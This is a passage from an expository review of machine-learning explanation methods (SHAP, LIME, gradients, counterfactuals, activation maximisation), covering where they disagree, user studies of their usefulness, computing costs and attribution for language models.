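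The choice of baseline can also reverse a ranking. If X₁ = 0.5 and X₂ = 2.2, the contributions from a baseline of zeros are 0.5 and 2.2, so X₂ ranks first. From the average case, where X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 2, they are 0.5 and 0.2, so X₁ ranks first. Across many cases, the two sets of contributions for X₂ are perfectly correlated because they always differ by 2. This may be why Koenen and Wright found high correlations between methods for each feature across the COMPAS data, even where the rankings for individual defendants disagreed.

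Two explanations can also give a feature opposite signs without either being wrong. One of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and called it "a clear disagreement". In the one-feature example from Kumar and colleagues, the score is 2 − (x − 1)² and its average is 0. At x = 1.5 the score is 1.75, so SHAP gives x a value of 1.75, while the gradient is −1. The SHAP value is positive because x has raised the score well above average, and the gradient is negative because raising x further would lower the score.

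Agreement between methods can also be misleading. Koenen and Wright cite a proof that gradient times input and the basic form of relevance propagation give identical results for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. An analyst who treated this agreement as independent confirmation would be counting one calculation twice. Someone can also design a model so that its explanations look harmless.

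### Necessity and sufficiency

Mothilal and colleagues use necessity and sufficiency to explain another reason that attributions and counterfactuals disagree. In the small model, the values of x₁ and x₂ at (1, 1, 1) are both necessary for class C and neither is sufficient, yet SHAP attributes more than twice as much to x₁ (3.5) as to x₂ (1.5).

The conflict shrinks if we measure necessity and sufficiency by degree. Suppose each feature is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A feature's degree of necessity is the chance that redrawing its value changes the class. Its degree of sufficiency is the chance that keeping its value and redrawing all the others leaves the class unchanged.

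| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP from zeros | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Degree of necessity | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Degree of sufficiency | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

All three measures rank the features in the same order. The 0.26 for x₃ equals the chance that a random input belongs to class C, so keeping x₃ does not make class C more likely.

Mothilal and colleagues associate counterfactuals with necessity, and LIME and SHAP with sufficiency, but SHAP mixes the two. Its value for x₂ averages the 0 points x₂ adds on its own, which is close to a measure of sufficiency, and the 3 points the score loses without x₂, which is closer to a measure of necessity.

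On real data, they measured a feature's necessity as the share of requested counterfactuals that a search could find by changing only that feature. They measured its sufficiency as the fall in that share when the search could change every other feature but not that one. In the 20-feature credit data, none of the top three features from LIME or SHAP had a necessity above 50 per cent, and their sufficiency was near zero. Features with higher attributions did tend to be more necessary.

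LendingClub was a partial exception because one feature, the lender's own loan grade, dominated the predictions. LIME ranked it first for 98 per cent of applicants, and changing it alone was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual. Sufficiency was still mostly below 20 per cent.

When a model combines many features, there may be no single value that guarantees its decision, so low sufficiency is not evidence against an attribution. It is more worrying if changing a lower-ranked feature produces more counterfactuals than changing a higher-ranked one. On hospital admission data with 222 features, changing the feature that LIME ranked third produced almost twice as many as changing the one it ranked first. LIME and SHAP also had almost no correlation on these data, although they agreed well on two datasets with eight features each. An auditor who used only LIME might have concluded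 that patients' demographic details hardly mattered, while SHAP and the counterfactuals suggested that they were important.

### Telling an error from an answer to another question

A disagreement between two explanations is an error if they measure the same property of the same model, with the same baseline, but give different results. Examples are two SHAP runs that give different values because their seeds differ, and two searches for the nearest counterfactual that return different distances. The remedy is more samples or a better search. At (1, 0, 1), the gradient for x₂ is 3 and its SHAP value is 0, but this isn't an error because the gradient measures sensitivity and SHAP measures contribution.

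The hospital result is harder to classify. LIME and SHAP measure different things, but Mothilal and colleagues used default settings, and sampling error could easily be larger with 222 features. Repeating each method with new seeds would help to separate the two causes. No such check can resolve the disagreement between SHAP and integrated gradients over how to divide credit for the smaller of two features, because that choice is a convention.

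*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement between methods during training. This could spare users some confusion, but it changes the model that the explanations describe. Agreement trained into a model is also poor evidence that the explanations are right.

Attribution and counterfactual methods can be made to address the same question without changing the model. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, generate a counterfactual image and use it as the baseline for the attribution, so that the map shows which differences between the two images affect the classifier's output. They check the map by copying the highlighted regions of the original into the counterfactual and measuring how far the output returns to its original value.

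In the small model, integrated gradients from the counterfactual (0.5, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 1) gives (2.5, 0, 0), which accounts for the whole difference between the scores. If the search had instead lowered x₂ to 1/6, integrated gradients would have given (0, 2.5, 0). The attribution and the counterfactual now agree in each case, but a user who sees only one pair will still miss the other necessary feature.

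## Whether explanations help people

Readers can learn little from an explanation even when it is faithful and stable. In the TCAV experiment with captioned pictures, people who judged networks from saliency maps did barely better than guessing. Whether an explanation helps also depends on the reader's task, such as predicting the model's output, finding the model's faults or deciding how to act on the output. Researchers ran most of the experiments on these tasks between 2020 and 2023 on older classifier designs, so the results may not hold for newer models.

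### Predicting the model's output

Suppose a reader sees one explanation of the small model, s = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1, 1). The reader then has to predict whether the model puts two other inputs in class C, which it does when s is above 2.5.

| Explanation at (1, 1, 1) | How a reader might use it | (0.6, 0.6, 1) | (0.65, 0.65, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (5, 3, 0) | lower the score in proportion to each change | 1.8, outside | 2.2, outside |
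| SHAP (3.5, 1.5, 0) | multiply each value by the feature and add | 3, inside | 3.25, inside |
| Counterfactual (0.5, 1, 1) | assume x₁ only has to exceed 0.5 | inside | inside |
| Model's actual score | | 2.28, outside | 2.57, inside |

The gradient leads to the right answer only for (0.6, 0.6, 1), while SHAP and the counterfactual lead to it only for (0.65, 0.65, 1). An experimenter who tested just one of these inputs could make either approach look better, depending on which input they chose.

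Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped 32 undergraduates predict the outputs of two classifiers. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how the model would classify an altered version of an input, before and after seeing an explanation of the original. Each student's answers before seeing explanations served as the control. Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs so that guessing the true label would not help.

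Each student used one of five kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule that makes the prediction very likely, such as the presence of a certain word. Decision Boundary, which resembles a counterfactual, edits the input step by step until the prediction changes. Prototype shows the typical case most similar to the input, chosen from a set, and Composite combines these three with LIME. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with significant results in bold. The last two columns group the same responses by type of test.

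| Method | Reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

The two significant results are modest evidence, because 20 comparisons at the 5 per cent level would produce one significant result by chance on average. The other results don't show that the methods are useless. For Decision Boundary on the income records, the margin of error was about 10 points either way, so the true effect could be a large gain or a small loss. On the reviews, Decision Boundary's edits produced odd phrases such as "simple in link", which gave students little idea of how the model would treat a different edit. Prototype also had a different task from the rest, because it is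 a classifier that explains its own predictions, not a post-hoc method.

Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate guesses about the model's output, so ratings are a poor substitute for testing whether people can predict what the model will do.

### When saliency maps help with prediction

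In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test of saliency maps with 1,150 crowd workers. About 240 people for each of three datasets passed the quality checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new pictures without maps. During the study phase, some groups each saw maps from one of six methods, another group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of what tends to catch the eye in a picture, regardless of the classifier. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the third round.

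| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped people significantly over the three rounds. The leaf task used two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape, and the methods that helped significantly were plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. No method helped in the fox task, where a ResNet-50 had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes and had misclassified half of the pictures shown.

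Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. When a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, people can tell what the classifier is using, but when it highlights a fox's ear, they can't tell whether the classifier responds to the ear's shape, size or colour. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more alike. Their explanation is plausible, but with only three datasets, some other difference between the tasks could account for the pattern. Automatic faithfulness scores did not predict which maps helped.

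### Generated images compared with photographs

Researchers mostly use activation maximisation to study units inside a network, so it has been tested differently. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that activated part of the Inception-V1 network strongly or weakly, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In an experiment with ten people, accuracy was 82 per cent with images generated by Olah and colleagues' method and 92 per cent with photographs from ImageNet. Without any reference images, accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

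People also answered faster and more confidently when shown photographs. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. When people saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73 per cent for photographs and 65 per cent for generated images.

However, the task may favour photographs. The photographs and the correct answer may share a background, as with the lawn mowers on grass, so a participant can succeed by matching backgrounds even if the unit ignores them. A fairer test would separate cues that normally occur together.

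Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed such a test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. Participants chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. The experiments involved 323 crowd workers, with 50 for each kind of reference image in the main comparison.

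Accuracy was about 67 per cent with generated images and between 66 and 67 per cent with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. A control group with no reference images reached 60 per cent. Always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered would have given 63 per cent. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers.

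The generated images therefore helped a little, but lacked the advantage that isolating a cause should give them. Both studies tested units inside one network using one method of generating images, so they do not show how well people would understand a class from images made by newer methods such as VITAL.

### Faults the user does not suspect

A user checking a model for faults may not know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer checking a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag in the image, but she has no reason to suspect this.

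In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, assessed dog-breed classifiers. Some classifiers were sound and others relied on a spurious cue. The researchers warned only one of the two groups of participants about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a ranking of the most influential training examples, or only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

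| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked without a warning, because no group clearly rejected the faulty model. But people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, while people without explanations rated both the same, so the explanations seem to have raised some doubt. Still, a median rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using the model. With a warning, only TCAV led people to reject it, and TCAV can test for a cue only after someone has named it.

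They also compared saliency maps automatically, using networks trained to rely on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The maps often highlighted the tag, even for networks that ignored it. For X-rays of hands, they measured how closely each map matched one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The four gradient-based methods averaged between 0.65 and 0.81 for networks that used the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for networks that did not. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to edit the picture and run the model again, but it doesn't prove that the network relies on the tag. No method reliably revealed when a network used background blur.

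*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown spurious cues. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial pictures in which people tried to identify the features that biased a model. Neither counterfactual nor concept-based explanations improved on a control condition without explanations.

### Faults planted in an image classifier

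In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 network by training it further on mislabelled pictures. One fault made the network classify pictures with a smiley emoji as "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time. Another made it classify pictures containing a fork as "cicada" 30.8 per cent of the time. Other faults responded to a texture across the whole picture, such as jellybeans or wood grain.

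A thousand people took part in a test of nine feature-synthesis tools, which construct images to reveal what triggers a chosen output. The tools included activation maximisation and several methods for making adversarial patches, small images that cause a misclassification when pasted into a picture. Each of the ten groups of 100 people saw images from one tool or from all nine. Participants chose each fault's trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

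No single tool let people identify more than half of the triggers on average. The best tools included methods that used an image generator to make adversarial patches, and one that searched real photographs for patches with a similar effect. Activation maximisation also did well when a small network generated the image, but the Fourier version was among the worst. The way the search represents an image can therefore matter as much as what it maximises. No tool worked reliably for the texture faults. Showing people images from all nine tools gave the best overall result, but not by a significant margin.

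Casper and colleagues also tried 16 attribution tools on pictures that already contained a trigger. Most struggled to beat an edge detector at locating it. They conclude that feature synthesis does "more with less", because it does not need examples of the trigger. However, no people took part in the attribution test. The researchers compared each map with the trigger's exact outline, whereas a person might recognise a smiley from a map that highlighted only its eyes.

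A stronger argument against attribution here is that someone who has pictures containing the trigger may not need a map. The emoji appeared in one of every 3,000 training pictures, all relabelled as "bullfrog". A collection of 1.3 million pictures would have about 430 of these, alongside roughly 1,300 genuine bullfrogs. About a quarter of the pictures labelled "bullfrog" would therefore contain the emoji, and anyone looking through them would notice. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study in which attribution maps were no more effective than the most similar training pictures.

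The planted faults may also be easier to find than ordinary ones, because this kind of training tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the output. But some of the triggers were stranger than anything a developer would encounter in practice.

### What one telling heatmap can do

Despite these results, people can still find a model's fault with a heatmap, and a single clear map can be enough. Researchers used heatmaps to discover the source tag in the horse pictures, which nobody had suspected. In the husky experiment, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps also predicted the biased classifier's output far better than a control group that had seen no maps.

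In both cases, the cue occupied a distinct area and looked out of place once highlighted. Reliance on a blurred background is harder to spot, because a map that follows the edge of a dog could mean that the network is using either the dog or its contrast with the blur. A sample of pictures can also miss a rare cue, just as it can miss a rare way for an image to be assigned to a class. Heatmaps can therefore give good reason to investigate a model, but finding nothing suspicious in them is only a weak reason to approve it.

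### Deciding what to do

Understanding a prediction does not always help with the decision that follows. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. If the radiologist has already found the lesion, the map adds no information about the diagnosis or what to do next.

Counterfactuals are closer to advice, but the nearest one may not be the most useful. Suppose class C means that a loan is refused, and that x₁ and x₂ always rise and fall together in practice. The nearest single-feature counterfactual to (1, 1, 1) lowers x₁ to 0.5. If the applicant does this, x₂ also falls to 0.5, and her score drops to 1.75, well below the 2.5 she needed. A counterfactual that accounted for the link would lower both features to only about 0.64. It is farther from the original input because two features change,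 but the applicant has to lower x₁ by less. A user study should therefore record what people achieve with each kind of advice, as well as which kind they prefer.

Explanations can also make decisions worse by encouraging over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A doctor who sees only its predictions overrules 10 of the 20 wrong ones and 4 of the 80 right ones, so she makes 86 correct decisions. If a persuasive explanation leads her to accept every prediction, she makes only 80 correct decisions, but the explanation would look successful in a study that measured only trust or agreement with the model.

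Several recent papers cite evidence of this problem. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) refers to experiments in which written explanations increased over-reliance, because people believed plausible text without checking it closely. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. Written explanations are not among the four families, but a tidy heatmap or a short list of SHAP values might have a similar effect.

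*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a finding that non-experts are more prone than experts to over-rely on a model because they are less able to judge whether it is right. It also reports that people are more likely to question a model when its visual and written explanations conflict. Disagreement between methods could therefore be useful if it prompts someone to check a doubtful prediction.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an experiment that highlighted only the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasoning. This increased agreement with the model and reduced over-reliance. But such highlighting could hide an unknown fault, as could choosing an explanation by intuition.

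### Explanations in everyday work

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence real workflows, and that researchers should define what explanations are for before inventing more methods. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 77 per cent as proposing new methods, 56 per cent as claiming to test faithfulness and only 11 per cent as including user studies. When the researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 88 per cent. They left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so the 11 per cent figure covers only the machine-learning community.

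They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most common kind, used by 71 per cent. More people chose a method because it was easy to implement (53 per cent) or popular (47 per cent) than because it had rigorous research behind it (29 per cent). Thirty-eight per cent had trouble fitting explanations into their workflows, and 44 per cent did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

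Yet 76 per cent of respondents said that explanations had helped at least moderately, which is in tension with the claim that explanations rarely matter in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. Both points are reasonable, but they weaken the survey as evidence for either side. The survey recorded opinions about usefulness and did not measure how often an explanation changed a decision or whether the decision improved as a result.

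Nearly a quarter of the respondents did not know which method to choose. The experiments described here are only a partial guide, because none tested all four families on the same task. Hase and Bansal compared LIME with something close to a counterfactual, and Casper and colleagues compared activation maximisation with adversarial patches. None measured whether people do better with SHAP than with activation maximisation, or with saliency maps than with generated images.

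Adding saliency maps to the planted-fault survey would require another group of participants who saw the same pictures without maps. A map of the smiley fault has to be made from a picture that contains the smiley, so participants given the map could pick the right answer from the picture alone.

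## What access, data and computing each method needs

A hospital that licenses a diagnostic network may be able to submit images and read the scores, but not access the network's activations or gradients. It can then use LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion, but not Grad-CAM, however well that method performs in tests. The table shows what each method usually needs to produce one explanation of a model with M features.

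| Method | Access | Data besides the input | Model runs | Type of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP | outputs | baseline or sample of data | 2^M or more | anything with few parts |
| KernelSHAP, LIME | outputs | baseline, sample or rule for altering inputs | hundreds to thousands | anything with removable parts |
| TreeSHAP | the trees | none, if the trees store their training counts | one pass through each tree | tables |
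| Occlusion | outputs | a filler, such as grey | one per region | anything with removable parts |
| Plain gradient | gradients | none | 1 | numerical |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | baseline | tens to hundreds | numerical |
| Grad-CAM | gradients and one layer's activations | none | 1 | images |
| Counterfactual search | outputs or gradients | none, or training data for a generator | hundreds to thousands | mainly tables and images |
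| Activation maximisation | usually gradients | none, or training data for a generator | hundreds to thousands | mainly images |

For the gradient methods, each run includes a backward pass.

### From one run to a million

Access to gradients mainly saves computation. Someone who sees only outputs can estimate a gradient by changing one feature at a time. For the small model, s = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂, this takes four runs, one at the input and one for each feature. A photograph with 150,000 input values needs 150,001 runs, so a counterfactual search of 1,000 steps would need about 150 million. With gradient access, the same search needs 1,000 backward passes. A loan model with 20 features needs only 21 runs per step, so lack of access matters much less for tables than for images.

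Exact SHAP needs the score for every subset of the features, which is 8 subsets for the small model, 1,048,576 for 20 features and over a billion for 30. The marginal rule multiplies this by the number of background cases, so 20 features and 100 cases take about 105 million runs. Dividing a photograph into 50 regions still leaves about 10¹⁵ subsets, so the software also has to sample orderings of the regions. One ordering takes 51 runs, and 40 orderings take about 2,000. Using regions makes the explanation coarser, because all the pixels in a region share one value.

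Exact Shapley values are practical to calculate when the input is divided into a few large parts. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) studies agents built on language models and treats five components of their instructions as the players, so the calculation needs only 32 combinations and no sampling.

Integrated gradients falls between these extremes, and its accuracy depends on the number of steps. If the software takes the gradient at the start of each of m equal steps, the small model's attributions at (1, 1, 1) are 3.5 − 1.5/m and 1.5 − 1.5/m. They add up to 4.85 with 20 steps and 4.99 with 300, instead of 5. A shortfall is a sign that more steps are needed, but errors in different pixels can cancel, so the total can look right when the attributions are wrong. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found 128 steps sufficient for AlexNet. *Computing Linear Restrictions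 of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exact values for three CIFAR-10 networks and found that the usual approximation was wrong by 25 to 45 per cent on average.

### Why TreeSHAP avoids the exponential cost

A decision tree sends each input through a series of splits to a leaf, which holds a number. Suppose a model has 20 features but the path to one leaf tests only x₁ and x₂. The other 18 features are dummies in the game for that leaf, so only four subsets matter instead of about a million. Because Shapley values are additive, the algorithm can then sum the values from all the leaves and trees.

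TreeSHAP does not list every subset of features, which would still number 1,024 for a leaf reached through ten splits. At each split, the input goes entirely down one branch if the feature is present, but is divided between the branches in proportion to the training examples that took each one if the feature is absent. These proportions multiply along the path, so the algorithm can keep one running total for each subset size. These totals are enough because Shapley's weights depend only on subset size.

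Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give the reduction in cost as

O(TL2^M) → O(TLD²)

for T trees with at most L leaves and a depth of D. With 100 features and a depth of 10, the last factor falls from about 10³⁰ to 100. They explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) presents a faster exact algorithm that uses polynomials.

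The saving matters most for whole datasets. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used records of 10,745 visits by kidney patients, with 333 features. They estimated that model-agnostic sampling would take almost two days of processor time for ordinary SHAP values, and over three years for values that separate out interactions between pairs of features. If the two days cover every visit, each takes about 16 seconds, which is acceptable for one patient.

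TreeSHAP's values are exact only in a limited sense, because the proportions it uses only approximate the conditional rule. They miss any relationship between present and absent features that the tree's splits don't capture. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no change to the algorithm can make it compute exact conditional values for a real dataset in polynomial time.

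*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the marginal and fixed-baseline rules are easier to compute. Polynomial time is enough for linear regression, single trees and groups of trees whose outputs are added. Under the same kind of assumption, it is not enough for neural networks or for groups of trees that vote on a class, even with one fixed baseline. Additivity cannot separate the trees when they vote, which is another reason to explain a score instead of the final decision. These worst-case results do not rule out good approximations.

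### Whether a method should depend on the architecture

Rumbelow, who co-wrote *Prototype Generation*, defends model-agnostic methods in her essay *Why I'm Working On Model Agnostic Interpretability*. These methods need only inputs and outputs, so the model could be a neural network, a support vector machine or a person in a box following instructions. Methods that rely on the internals of today's networks may stop working if a new architecture replaces them, and she expects adapting these methods to be difficult even if the new design is fairly similar. Vision transformers already caused this problem for Grad-CAM, and TreeSHAP is tied even more closely to one kind of model.

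One commenter on the essay replied that a method can use a model's internals and still work on new architectures, and expected such methods to be the ones that matter. Plain gradients support the first claim because they can be computed for any model whose output changes smoothly with its input. They also depend only on the function a network computes, as the implementation invariance axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues requires. Layer-wise relevance propagation violates that axiom, so Rumbelow's concern applies much more to some methods that use a model's internals than to others.

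Another commenter imagined a classifier that recognises dolphins in water by the blue background and dolphins out of water by their shape. Someone who altered only pictures of dolphins in water might never discover that the classifier also uses shape. Tracing the part of the network that responds to those pictures could show what else activates it. This is an argument for having access to the network's internals, although testing more varied pictures could also reveal the use of shape.

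### Attributing a language model's output

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. The score has a gradient with respect to these numbers, so one backward pass can produce a saliency map over a prompt.

Researchers disagree about whether integrated gradients improves on this. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that it performs poorly on language models, because the embeddings along the path don't correspond to real text and the largest gradients occur there. In one example, it gave most of the credit to the earliest tokens and obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested, both on language models and on models that also read images. The two papers used different tasks, so testing the method on a few prompts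 with known answers is better than relying on either paper's result.

Memory is also an obstacle with long prompts. *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (2025) replaces integrated gradients with a single embedding gradient, because the paper's version of integrated gradients must store attention weights and their gradients for every layer. A 32,000-token prompt has about a billion pairs of tokens, and each attention head has one weight per pair. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, at two bytes per weight, the weights alone would fill about 2,000 gigabytes.

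When SHAP and occlusion remove words from a text, they can change the meaning of what remains. *SPEX* (2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Deleting "never" reverses the meaning, and deleting "fails" makes the sentence ungrammatical. *SPEX* replaces each missing word with a mask marker, which preserves the word's position but still produces unusual text.

The two words also work as a pair, so separate values for each can mislead. *SPEX* estimates such interactions by assuming that only a few of the possible combinations matter. *ProxySPEX* (2025), designed to need fewer model runs, analyses texts with 256 to 512 features and finds that about 200 terms often describe the model's behaviour almost as well as far more terms do.

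For longer prompts, the parts have to be passages instead of words. *TracLLM* (2025) searches long contexts by scoring large sections, keeping the best K and dividing those further. If K is 5 and each section splits in two, each round scores at most ten sections, so searching 1,024 passages takes about ten rounds, or at most 100 scores. *TracLLM* proves that sections containing important passages get positive Shapley values when any one important passage is enough to produce the output or when all of them are necessary, but real prompts may fit neither case.

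A language model usually outputs a sequence of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. A word in the prompt can therefore influence the answer through an intermediate step in the reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links each generated token to the earlier ones and traces these links back to the prompt. In a simplified example, a prompt word has a direct influence of 0.3 on the answer and 0.5 on an intermediate token, which in turn has an influence of 0.4 on the answer. The word's total influence on the answer is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The method needs an attribution for every generated token, so longer answers take more computing to explain.

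Random outputs add to the computing SHAP needs. Suppose a model ignores a sentence and answers "yes" 80 per cent of the time with or without it. One run with the sentence and one without will give different answers 32 per cent of the time, and the difference will be wrongly attributed to the sentence. Averaging repeated runs would reduce this noise but multiply an already large amount of computing. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, show that Shapley's guarantees assume a fixed output for each input, and that only some ways of applying SHAP to a language model preserve them. They also find a trade-off between speed and agreement with the exact values. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies fixed-baseline Shapley values to financial text, names the computing required as a notable limitation.

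Attributing an output to a model's internal components involves the same choice between many runs and one backward pass. Testing the components by changing them one at a time takes a forward pass for each, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) considers about 14,000 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Doubling the prompt length also roughly quadruples the attention computation in each pass. The paper's proposed method needs one backward pass for all the components.

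### Counterfactual prompts

A counterfactual search on text usually swaps keywords, such as "terrible" for "great" in a film review, and runs the model after each change. With 20 candidate words and five replacements for each, trying every one-word change takes 100 runs, and trying every two-word change takes another 4,750.

Asking the language model to write its own counterfactual takes much less computing. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), LLaMA-3.1-70B had to revise a maths problem so that the answer became 25. When given the revised problem, it answered 26. Such failures were common, and leaving the original answer in the prompt strongly affected the result. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) therefore recommends checking each counterfactual in a new conversation, which takes only one more run.

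When the output is free text, a counterfactual method also needs a definition of what counts as a different decision. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) uses a second program, usually another model, to score or classify the output. The counterfactual then explains the language model and the second program together, so an error in the second program can look like a change in the language model's behaviour.

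### Generating text that activates a unit

Activation maximisation changes an image in small steps, but text consists of discrete tokens, which cannot be changed gradually. The search can treat embeddings as continuous and replace each result with the nearest real token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) warn in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that the replacement may activate the unit only weakly. Rumbelow's method for finding prompts keeps the embeddings closer to real tokens by penalising distance from the nearest token during the search.

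A more common solution uses the gradient only to suggest which tokens to try. It represents a token as a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the rest. The gradient of the activation with respect to this list estimates how much each replacement would raise the activation. The program then runs the model on the most promising replacements and keeps the best.

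These runs are necessary because changing a word is too large a step for the gradient to predict its effect reliably. Suppose each token's embedding is a single number e, and the unit's activation is −(e − 1)². If the current token is at e = 0, the slope there is 2, so the gradient predicts a rise of 2 for switching to a token at e = 1 and 6 for one at e = 3. The activation actually rises by 1 for the first token and falls by 3 for the second.

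Thompson and colleagues searched for 12-token prompts with Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model. In each of 300 rounds, they kept eight prompts and tried 32 replacements for each, for a total of about 77,000 model runs. They also rewarded fluent text to varying degrees. One fairly fluent prompt ended "can quickly startle your", and the model's most likely next word was "dog". Prompts that scored higher for "dog" were gibberish. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that prompts from such searches consist mainly of punctuation and rare nouns, much as unconstrained image searches produce noise.

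Later work mostly targets features, which are directions in a model's activations that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to separate. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested 205 of these features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using texts of 10 to 100 tokens. On the Gemma features, Thompson and colleagues' method produced a stronger activation 97 per cent of the time than text written by GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had a description of each feature and examples that activated it. GPT-4o's text was more fluent, so access to gradients gave stronger activations but not more readable explanations.

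In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) reduced the search to 25 rounds for ten-token prompts, which took about 80 seconds per run on one graphics processor with Gemma 2 2B. At that speed, running it once for each of the 16,384 features in a typical autoencoder for this model would take about 15 days. Searching a large collection of text for the strongest examples can cover thousands of features at once, so it needs less computing for a broad survey. Generating prompts needs less computing for a few features, and it can reveal triggers that are rare in ordinary text. Thompson and colleagues found that a unit that responds to phrases such as "for example" also responded strongly to the misspelling "exmaple".
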